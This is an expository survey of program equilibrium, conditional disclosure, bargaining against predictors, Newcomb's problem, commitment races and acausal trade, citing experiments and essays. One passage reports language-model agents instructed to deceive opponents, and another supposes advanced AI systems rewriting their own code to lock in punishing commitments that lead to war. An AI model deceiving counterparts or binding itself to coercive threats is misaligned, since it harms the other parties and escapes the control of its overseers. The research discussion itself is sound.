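For example, suppose DupocBot believes there is a 70 percent chance that it faces another DupocBot, a 20 percent chance that it faces a program that always cooperates and a 10 percent chance that it faces one that always defects. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.9, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if its caution is 1. DupocBot can now be exploited, because a defector may happen to produce this belief.

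### When a partial view changes nothing

Information about the other program does not always help. Suppose Bob's program can see only which programming language Ann used. She can write a cooperator or a defector in any language, so knowing the language does not help Bob's program predict what hers will do.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program she might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, there is another program that takes that action on receiving that belief and looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

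To prove this, suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but Ann's action is not a best response to Bob's. She could replace her program with one that looks the same and takes the best response. Bob's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so Ann would do better, which contradicts equilibrium. Conversely, any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game can still be played in equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that ignores its belief and always takes the equilibrium action.

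The theorem helps explain why Wärneryd's two classes are enough for cooperation. Ann can't switch from cooperating with class 1 to defecting against it without changing her own class. But if Bob could test her program only on a known set of inputs, she could make it behave well on those and defect on the rest.

### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues studied how much transparency cooperation requires, using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. The players chose from eight programs.

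| Program | When it cooperates | Opponents it treats differently from TitForTatBot | Belief when facing TitForTatBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | 3 | 4.4% |
| DefectBot | Never | 5 | 0.7% |
| TitForTatBot | If the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 0 | 65.3% |
| DBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot | 3 | 4.4% |
| OBot | If the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 4 | 1.8% |
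| EBot | If the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies it | 2 | 10.8% |
| DupocBot | If it proves that the opponent will cooperate | 2 | 10.8% |
| CupodBot | Unless it proves that the opponent will defect | 4 | 1.8% |

The researchers first simulated 1,000 populations in which the programs had a perfect view of each other. Each population started with a random mixture of programs, and those that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all of them, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Those two are vulnerable on their own. For instance, TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, but OBot defects against TitForTatBot.

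They then blurred each program's view of its opponent. Each belief about the opponent's identity gives every program a probability proportional to exp(−d/T), where d is that program's distance from the real opponent and T controls the blur. One kind of map measures distance by behaviour, counting the opponents that two programs treat differently, as in the third column. The other kind counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. In both cases, the transparency level t, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the view removes.

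The last column of the table shows the belief at a behavioural transparency of about 0.48, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

This table gives the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution | Behavioural maps | Code-based maps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
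| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Less cautious programs need little information to cooperate. A transparency of 0.07 is like narrowing eight equally likely programs down to seven. These programs can cooperate at a lower transparency if they see each other's code than if they see each other's behaviour, while the reverse is true for more cautious programs.

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these thresholds. Below them, none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

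The formula explains the figure of 0.48. At that transparency, two TitForTatBots cooperate and neither player can gain by switching programs. The most tempting switch is to DupocBot. When DupocBot faces TitForTatBot, it assigns a total probability of 80.5 percent to the programs it would cooperate with (TitForTatBot, DupocBot and CooperateBot), just above the 80 percent that a caution of 0.8 requires. At a transparency of 0.47, the total falls just below 80 percent, so DupocBot defects. TitForTatBot's belief about DupocBot still leads it to cooperate, so a player who switches to DupocBot gets 3 instead of 2, and mutual cooperation is no longer stable.

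At a caution of 1, cooperation requires full transparency partly because of the formula. Unless the view is perfect, every belief leaves some probability on every program in the library. Each program except CooperateBot would defect against at least one of them, so it can never be certain enough to cooperate. If an imperfect view could rule out some programs completely, cooperation might be possible with less transparency.

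### What the thresholds depend on

If the threshold of 0.48 depends on what DupocBot does, it could easily be different in a library without DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues tested other libraries only with programs that could see each other perfectly. Full cooperation remained an equilibrium in libraries of seven, ten and twelve programs. Every population reached it in the libraries of seven and twelve, and 97.5 percent did in the library of ten. The library of ten included a program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage because it can exploit that program and DupocBot can't.

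The results also depend on two match-ups that nobody has fully solved, DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against EBot. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which it does because it searches for a proof that DefectBot will cooperate and finds none. To cooperate with DBot, DupocBot would therefore have to prove that one of its own searches fails, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. The match-up with EBot is similar.

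The thresholds above assume no such proof exists. If one does, DupocBot cooperates with both programs, and about 96 percent of populations reach full cooperation with a perfect view. With a blurred view, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, it also becomes possible in several separate ranges of low transparency. The finding that a clear enough view supports cooperation is therefore much more secure than any of the exact figures.

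### Disclosing a secret on condition

Programs may also have private information about their owners, such as how strong an army is. Someone with good news usually wants to prove it, so others can take silence as bad news. This inference fails if the proof would also expose something the other side can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example about two countries on the verge of war. I have added numbers to it.

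Countries A and B dispute territory worth 100. A makes one final offer, and they fight if B refuses. There is a 20 percent chance that B has a strong army, and only B knows whether it does. B wins a war 70 percent of the time if it is strong and 30 percent if it is weak, and fighting takes 10 from each side. B therefore expects 60 from a war if it is strong and 20 if it is weak. If A offers 60, B always accepts and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, it keeps 80 when B is weak and expects 20 from a war when B is strong, for an average of 68. So A offers 20, even though B will fight if it is strong.

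B could invite inspectors to confirm that its army is strong, but they would also discover which of two places is B's weak point. A sneak attack there would gain A 5 and take 15 from B. An attack on the wrong place would lose A 10, so A won't attack without knowing which place is weak. After an inspection, A would offer 60 and then attack, leaving B with 45. A strong B does better by fighting, so it refuses the inspection.

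Both countries do better if B can make disclosure conditional. B's program admits the inspectors only if A's program commits to offering 65 to a strong B and never attacking the weak point. A strong B then gets 65 instead of 60, and A gets 35 instead of 20. If the inspectors find a weak army, A offers 20 as before.

More generally, each program in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model reveals its secret only to programs that follow the same plan, and punishes all others without revealing anything to them. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to. In particular, they can support every efficient outcome, which unconditional disclosure cannot always do.

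The simplest version works only between programs that follow exactly the same plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a more flexible version, based on Oesterheld's program that halts at random with probability ε. When ε is 1 percent, a player who departs from the plan can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

In practice, a program's code may contain the secret that its owner wants to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment, where they can read each other and report only the actions and disclosures they agree on. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes its contents.

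If Country B could reveal just part of its information, it could prove its strength without exposing its weak point and would not need conditional disclosure. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) point this out in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper. They also show that in some other games, players who can reveal part of their information still end up worse off than they need to be.

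### Language models that read and write strategies

Most of these results assume that a program can interpret what it sees. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

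The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time. It was still right 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was following the logic, not just recognising labels such as "tit for tat". Models were less accurate at predicting strategies with random elements. Overall accuracy can also hide a tendency to trust defectors, as it can in people who try to spot cooperators. The question was also easy, since it involved only one very simple opponent. Models have improved since, and Duclaux and colleagues report that AI agents wrote most of their computer-checked proofs, which cover much trickier pairs of programs.

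In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each program received the opponent's code as input. After every ten-round match, the agents could study the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped.

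The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. In evolutionary simulations based on the average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could form a stable population. In a more complex game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler and began to resemble tit-for-tat, which needs only the record of past moves. In a ten-round match, a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading any code, which is impossible in a single round, so the experiment is weak evidence about program equilibrium.

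### Strategies in plain language

Glass (2026) recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. In his own tournament, described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, each strategy is a short document in ordinary language rather than code. A language model reads two documents at a time and decides what the first strategy would do to the second.

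The first player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. The players then swap roles. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so the payoff from x units is ln(1 + x). A dictator who shares gives up ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68, and the recipient gains ln 31, or about 3.43. A strategy therefore gains overall if sharing with five others persuades one more to share with it.

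Each of Glass's nine strategies played every strategy, including itself. These are the results for five of them, with scores worked out from the model's decisions:

| Strategy | Rule | Shares given | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators unless they are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.0 |
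| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.4 |

All seven conditional strategies beat the two unconditional ones. Selfish did worst because only Generous shared with it. Selfish would have done much better in a tournament with many Generous entries.

Cooperation coalition and Chivalry take from each other. Cooperation coalition punishes Generous for supporting defectors, and Chivalry punishes anyone who would take from Generous.

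A strategy in this game does better if it is easy to read. Tennenholtz's program fails to recognise a partner whose code differs by one character. A language model can recognise the same policy in different words, but it can also misread a cooperative policy as hostile. With these payoffs, a strategy loses about five times as much when a misreading leads another dictator to take from it as when it shares by mistake.

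## A bargainer who can predict the other's demand

Strategies in Glass's tournament did better if others could read them easily. Being easy to read can also help when two parties bargain over a fixed sum, and the one who is better at reading the other may get the smaller share.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game that Vladimir Slepnev presented in 2011. A person and a computer program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The program can predict the person's number perfectly by simulating her. She can't simulate the program, but she has heard that it is a very good predictor. She writes 9, and the program predicts this, so the most it can get is $1.

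| She writes | Program's best response | She gets | Program gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | Any number | 10 or 0 | 0 |

She writes 9 rather than 10 because at 10 the program would get nothing no matter what it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0. Predicting her number perfectly has the same effect as seeing it before choosing a reply. This makes her the leader and the program the follower, even if they write at the same moment.

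Her plan works only if the program always plays its best response. If it wrote 5 regardless of its prediction, she would get nothing by writing 9 and would do best to write 5 too. She must also know how the program responds. If she expected it to write 5, she would write 5, and if she were timid and wrote 3, it would get 7. The ability to predict therefore helps against someone who doesn't know about it, as the decoded cables helped Hughes, but hurts against someone who does.

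Writing 9 can be her better choice even if the program sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability p and otherwise assumes that she will write 5. She then gets 9p on average by writing 9 and 5 for certain by writing 5, so 9 is better when p is above 5/9, or about 56 percent.

Soares and Fallenstein were looking for an ideal way for AI systems to make decisions, and they found it unsatisfactory that more predictive power could harm an agent. Game theorists would be less surprised, since the follower in Bagwell's game also did worse because it saw the leader's move. That follower could choose not to look, but it may be hard to keep a program from working out the other player's number when it is able to.

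### Newcomb's problem

The same difficulty arises without any bargaining in Newcomb's problem, a famous puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1 million or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in box B if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

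| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes only B** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to causal decision theory, which compares actions by what they cause, the agent should take both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in box B and taking both always gets it $1,000 more. According to evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's own choice as evidence, it should take only box B. If the predictor is right with probability p, agents who take one box average $1,000,000 × p, and those who take both average $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p). Taking one box has the higher average if p is above 50.05 percent, which is just above chance.

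*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. Its example agent, Fiona, thinks of herself as choosing the output of a decision procedure. The predictor understands that procedure and has already worked out its output, so she thinks it foolish to imagine acting differently without also imagining a different prediction. She doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal back in time. She takes one box and leaves rich, while Carl, who reasons causally, leaves poor because the predictor can follow his argument for taking both boxes as easily as he can.

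The predictor only has to understand how Carl and Fiona each reason; it doesn't need to run a copy of either. This kind of general understanding may also let distant agents cooperate.

### An agent that simulates the predictor

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, proposed a version in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor in full detail, but the predictor can't simulate the agent and relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions.

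The agent simulates the predictor and learns what is in box B. It then treats the contents as fixed, like the $1,000 in box A, and takes both boxes. The predictor can't do the agent's calculations, but it knows that the agent will simulate it and then take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent too slow to run the simulation might have got $1 million.

Slepnev turned this story into a mathematical problem in 2011. His agent looks through all proofs up to some great length for statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this amount", then takes the action with the highest amount it has proved. The predictor can look only through much shorter proofs. But it has one extra axiom, which is that the agent's proof system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. The predictor can then reason as follows:

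1. The agent has time to simulate me, so it will prove that box B contains some amount X.
2. It will therefore prove that it gets X by taking one box and X + $1,000 by taking both.
3. It would take one box only if it also proved that doing so gets it more than X + $1,000.
4. If it then did take one box, its proofs would give two different amounts for the same action, and its proof system would be inconsistent.
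5. The agent will therefore take both boxes.

This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, although it doesn't know X when it starts.

The agent does better if the two sides swap advantages, so that the predictor has plenty of time but weak axioms and the agent has little time but strong ones. The agent can no longer simulate the predictor, but it can prove that the predictor's system proves only true statements. It can then prove that the predictor will expect it to take one box if and only if it does. From this it proves that taking one box gets it $1 million, so it takes one box.

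One reply is that Drescher's agent should decide before it simulates the predictor. If it first decides to take only box B, and the predictor understands this, box B will be full. The agent then has to avoid looking, or at least avoid acting on what it sees, much as Alice in the startup example had to show that she could no longer simulate her partner. It also has to recognise the situation before thinking hard about the predictor, and an agent that thinks fast may not do so in time.

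In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) builds this idea into the agent's design. His agent uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a kind of internal betting market and improves them the longer it runs. The agent uses the early probabilities to choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, and sticks to it as the probabilities improve. When the agent chooses, it hasn't yet worked out what the predictor will do, so it can still expect the box to be full if its policy is to take one box.

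Demski still calls the method "just a dirty trick". An agent that chooses its policy too early relies on probabilities that are close to chaotic, while one that chooses too late already knows things it would have done better to ignore. He leaves open whether there is a principled way to decide when to choose.

Another reply is that the problem is unfair. A contest that rewards only those who choose the first option in alphabetical order shows nothing about good decisions. Defenders of Newcomb's problem say it differs from such a contest because the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not how. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* accepts this defence for the original problem but doubts that it works for Drescher's problem. There, the predictor can predict only agents whose algorithms are simple enough, so how the agent decides does matter.

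This complaint is weaker if the agent faces the same problem many times. A predictor that has seen the agent take both boxes a hundred times can predict its next choice without understanding its algorithm. Fairness is also irrelevant in a bargain, because nobody can make the person who writes 9 ignore what she knows about the program.

### Ignorance as a strategy

Schelling argued in 1960 that a bargainer can gain by not knowing something, as long as the other side knows that he doesn't know it. A threat works only on someone who receives it. Cutting his telephone line protects a man from threats by telephone only if the caller knows the line is cut. Otherwise the caller may try to threaten him anyway, and carry out the threat when he doesn't respond.

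The game of Chicken shows both the value and the danger of predicting what the other side will do. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The first driver can win by visibly throwing her steering wheel out of the window, just as Ann could win by committing at the one-lane bridge. If the second driver can predict her perfectly, she only has to decide firmly to go straight. Neither method works if she can see that he is blindfolded and he can't predict her. In one equilibrium of that game, each driver goes straight 10 percent of the time and gets an average payoff of −0.1. This is much better for him than the −1 he gets when he sees her throw out the wheel. But they also crash one time in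 a hundred, which never happens if he can see and always plays his best response.

In the demand game, a program would probably get much more than 1 if the other player could see that it couldn't predict their demand. Any pair of demands that adds up to 10 would then be an equilibrium, and an even split is the obvious one to expect.

### An experiment on refusing to look

Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, tested whether people see the advantage of ignorance. He ran the demand game with 254 people at the University of Copenhagen in 2006, using 100 points, worth about $3.60, instead of 10 dollars. Player A made a demand, then player B made one. Each person kept the same role for 15 rounds and played with a randomly chosen partner each time. After every round, both players learned what the other had done.

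In the main version, B first decided whether he would see A's demand before making his own. A learned his choice and then made her demand. If B looks, A should ask for 99 or all 100 points, since B can do no better than accept what is left. If B refuses to look, an even split is the natural outcome, so he should refuse.

More than 60 percent of B players chose to look in the first round. The share fell steadily, and by the end it was below 15 percent. Here are the results over all 15 rounds:

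| | B refused to look | B chose to look |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 382 | 158 |
| A's average demand | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| B's average demand | 50.2 | 42.8 |
| Demands were compatible | 93% | 76% |
| A's average earnings | 46.1 | 45.9 |
| B's average earnings | 46.3 | 31.2 |

B players earned about 15 points more by refusing to look, but A players earned almost the same either way. The extra points came from deals that would otherwise have failed. When B looked, A asked for more, and B often responded to a high demand by asking for more than was left, so both got nothing. About a quarter of the A players whose partners looked earned zero. A's most profitable demand against a partner who looked was 65, far below the theoretical optimum of 99. The person who writes 9 in Slepnev's game would take a real risk against a human predictor, because people often refuse to play a best response to a greedy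 demand.

In another version, B had no choice about looking and always saw A's demand, and both players knew this. B earned more in this version than after choosing to look. A asked for 60.2 on average and B earned 34.6, compared with 63.3 and 31.2 when B had chosen to look. Poulsen suggests that A took B's choice to look as a sign that B would accept a bad deal. A did not resent B's refusal to look, and asked for more than half in only 5 of the 382 meetings where B had refused.

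Poulsen also ran two versions in which A didn't know whether B would look. Ignorance has no strategic value in that case, and most B players looked, 82 percent when they decided before A made a demand and 89 percent when they decided afterward. In the first of these versions, B players who looked earned 33.7 on average, and those who didn't earned 21.4. This fits Schelling's point that ignorance helps only if the other side knows about it.

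Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, estimate that the share of B players who refused to look in the main version rose by 3.5 percentage points per round. In the version where A didn't know B's decision, most players looked from the start and there was no significant trend. Poulsen's explanation is that people come to the laboratory believing that information is good, which is true in most of life, and have to unlearn it. If so, someone who negotiates one house purchase every ten years would have little chance to learn this compared with players who had 15 rounds with full feedback.

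Weaker bargainers seem to find other ways to protect themselves. Poulsen describes an experiment by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy in which one player proposed how to divide a sum of money and the other could only accept or reject the proposal. Responders got 39 percent when they answered for themselves, and 49 percent when they sent a delegate whose pay depended on the share she brought back and the proposer could see the terms. None of them chose the extreme terms that theory recommends, which pay the delegate only if she brings back nearly everything.

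### A race to commit

If committing before learning about the other side gives an advantage, both sides have a reason to commit early. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they will give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

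An agent commits "first" here if the other learns of its commitment before making their own. If one agent commits on Monday and the other on Friday, and neither knows about the other's commitment, then neither is first and their commitments may clash.

Suppose each side in the demand game can commit to 9 immediately or think first. If only one commits, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. If both think first, they agree on 5 each. If both commit, they get nothing. This is another game of Chicken, in which committing immediately corresponds to driving straight. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each commits with probability 0.8, because committing then yields an average of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 and thinking first yields 5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8. Both commit 64 percent of the time, and each side averages 1.8 instead of the 5 it would get if both thought first.

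Kokotajlo is mainly worried about advanced AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by changing their own code. In his example, two of them think briefly about game theory and commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, these commitments lead them to war.

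These two standards can differ even in simple cases. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing ten tons of grain and Bob has no use for more than five. The Nash solution gives them five tons each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two-thirds of the most they could hope for, which is ten tons for Ann and five for Bob, so Ann gets 6.67 tons and Bob gets 3.33. If each has committed to the standard that favours them, they demand 11.67 tons in total, though both can sincerely say they asked only for a fair share.

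One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make wiser commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have become wise. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that people also find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't commit to it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, and nobody has observed such a race between AI systems of the kind he describes. The argument also assumes that the other side will learn of a commitment in time and believe it.

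### Policies that ignore what the agent learns

The most popular remedy among decision theorists is an **updateless** agent, which chooses its whole policy using its initial beliefs and follows that policy whatever it learns later. It can still react to what it sees, but only in the ways that looked best at the start.

Soares and Fallenstein show the appeal with a story about blackmail. A researcher who can perfectly predict a wealthy trading program can release a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He hates risk and will release the virus only if he is sure that the program will pay. A program that plays its best response will pay once the virus is out, so he releases it. An updateless program would refuse to pay, and he foresees this, so he doesn't release it. In the demand game, a program with a policy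 of writing 5 even when the other player writes a higher number would get 5 from a person who knew about the policy.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on such theories, objects that the best policy depends on the beliefs an agent starts with. If each driver in Chicken starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance the other will go straight, going straight averages 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and swerving averages −0.05. If both adopt a policy of going straight whatever they later learn, they crash. A driver whose policy allowed it to respond to the other's plan would have swerved, but the other driver could then have exploited it.

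Defenders of updateless agents answer that these agents needn't fear information, because they can decide in advance which facts to act on. Soto agrees, but points out that an agent has to decide this while it still knows little, and may decide badly. If it waits until it knows more, its decision depends on what it has learned, and others can exploit that. He thinks no rule avoids this trade-off between learning and resisting manipulation for every set of starting beliefs. This seems right, though it leaves room for policies that work well against the opponents an agent is likely to meet.

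One such policy is to refuse greedy demands only some of the time. Suppose the program in the demand game uses 5 as the fair share and accepts a demand of 9 with probability 0.55. Someone who writes 9 then averages 4.95, slightly less than she would get by writing 5. More generally, the program can accept a demand of x with a probability just under 5/x. If the other side thinks 6 is fair, they still reach a deal about five times in six, whereas they would never reach one if both sides held rigidly to their own figures. But the policy deters only people who know about it before they commit. Against someone who has already written 9, the program averages 0.45 less than it would by always accepting.

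### Commitments that can be taken back

Another remedy is to delay when commitments become binding. Agents could register their commitments with a shared system, such as a public blockchain or an international body, and each commitment would become binding only after one minute. In Chicken, this would be like giving drivers who had thrown out their steering wheels a last chance to take them back.

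Suppose Alice throws out her wheel at one second past the hour and Bob, who hasn't noticed, throws out his a second later. In the ordinary game, they would now be certain to crash. Here, each must file a final decision in a code that nobody else can read until the minute is up. Because Bob threw his wheel out second, only his decision may depend on the other's. He can file "I take my wheel back unless Alice takes hers back", while Alice can file only a yes or no to taking hers back. Both know who was first, so both can expect Alice to go straight and Bob to swerve.

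The system also has to stop Alice and Bob from convincing each other early that their decisions are final, or they would race to do so. Under one rule, anyone who learns a final decision before the minute is up can cancel it, so Alice would be foolish to show Bob hers.

This would help with accidental clashes, but it has obvious gaps. Bob could still refuse to swerve in the hope of frightening Alice. Either could hire a trusted agent to file a decision they had announced publicly. Most importantly, the system works only if agents can't make equally firm commitments elsewhere, and an agent that can rewrite its own code can do so without a register. The system also doesn't help two agents who commit years before they hear of each other, the case that worries Kokotajlo most.

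### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents have no real need to hurry. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) An agent can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided it doesn't simulate the other side until it has finished. Until then, nobody can threaten it, because it hasn't looked at any threats. This is like Schelling's cut telephone line, except that both sides cut it.

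Two agents who commit without looking may still ask for too much, so the proposal includes a mild punishment in place of all-out war. Suppose each side claims 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49 percent, then destroys another half a percent for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. Each side's losses lead it to destroy more of the other's share, but the process settles when both have 47 percent, since 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47.

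If both sides follow this rule, each gets its claim minus twice the overlap between the two claims, or nothing if that is negative. In the example, the claims overlap by 2 percent, so each side gets 51 − 4 = 47 percent.

| First side claims | Second side claims | First side gets | Second side gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 49% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| 51% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| 70% | 51% | 28% | 9% |

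(In the first row, 2 percent is left over, and the proposal has a backup rule for sharing it.) The second stage of punishment is meant to deter gamblers. Without it, a side that claimed 70 percent would get all 70 against a partner who claimed 30, and would still get 49 percent against one who claimed 51. The second stage cuts that 49 percent to 28. The rule is also hard on the more reasonable side, which gets only 9 percent.

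The author soon became less confident in the proposal. On 13 April 2025, the author put the chance that it works at 75 percent, because an agent that thinks carefully about what to claim might accidentally imagine the other side accurately, and so learn of a threat before committing itself. Three days later, the author described a possibly fatal flaw involving an agent that has turned itself into "a rock with an ultimatum". Such an agent, like the person who writes 9, has made one demand and can no longer bargain.

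An agent that has committed to punish all greedy demands gets little or nothing when it meets a rock. It would do better to add an exception and yield to any rock that became one before learning of the exception. The exception doesn't reward anyone who becomes a rock in order to exploit it, so every agent has a reason to add it. But rocks that committed in ignorance then get what they demand, so an agent can win by committing before it learns anything about the others, and agents again race to commit first.

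Another contributor commented on the post that agents would learn to distrust rocks. If most rocks turn out to have been created by greedy bargainers to conceal their role, others will start to refuse all rocks, and becoming one will stop being profitable. The author thought this might be a better argument than the original, but it requires the greedy bargainer to anticipate the refusal, and a simple agent may not be able to predict a more complex one. The author now defends the more modest claim that the punishment rule keeps the damage small if two commitments overlap a little.

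## Trade between agents who cannot communicate

The bargainers in the last section would eventually learn each other's demands. Some philosophers and computer scientists study agents who will never hear from each other, such as the inhabitants of two galaxies too far apart for any signal to travel between them. In **acausal trade**, two such agents each do something the other values, because each expects the other to reason the same way. The trade is acausal because neither agent's decision causes the other's. It makes sense only for agents who care what happens in places they will never see, as people do when they hope that strangers abroad are not suffering.

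Trade between agents who cannot communicate builds on superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's term for the idea that a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) combines this idea with the view from modern physics that the universe is vast. Such a universe probably contains many agents who think much as humans do but have different goals, and all of them could gain by taking each other's goals into account. Researchers now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The field is small, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of this work, *Overview*, says the topic is not currently one of the center's priorities.

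### When helping is worthwhile

Suppose that Alice loses c by helping Bob and gains b if he helps her. Let p be the chance that he helps if she does, and q the chance that he helps if she doesn't. She expects pb − c from helping and qb from not helping, so she should help if (p − q)b is greater than c.

Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, gives an example in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. If Alice's decision to help makes Bob 50 percentage points more likely to help, she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Here are some other values of p and q in the same game:

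| Bob helps if she does (p) | Bob helps if she doesn't (q) | (p − q) × $3 | Her gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 45% | 5% | $1.20 | $0.20 |
| 90% | 70% | $0.60 | −$0.40 |

Bob is much more likely to help in the last row than in the second, but Alice should help only in the second. However likely Bob is to help, Alice has no reason to help if he would be almost as likely to do so without her help.

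The same calculation applied to translucent firms, but there the gap between p and q came from the chance of a leak. No information can leak between galaxies, so here the gap has to come from a similarity between the two agents or from their ability to work out how the other decides.

Alice therefore needs to know, without ever having met Bob, what he wants, whether she can supply it, and whether he can work out the same about her. She also needs to know that he probably exists. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he does, her influence falls from 50 points to 30, and she expects only $0.90 back for her dollar.

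### Which decision theories count the dependence

For an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT), p and q are always equal, so she never helps. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that helping such an agent would be foolish, because she would not return the favour.

Evidential decision theory counts the whole gap between p and q. Functional decision theory, which Fiona followed in Newcomb's problem, counts it only if it comes from the way the two agents decide. The two theories could disagree if, say, Alice and Bob had both inherited a gene that makes people generous. Treutlein (2023) notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that some variants of CDT count the dependence too.

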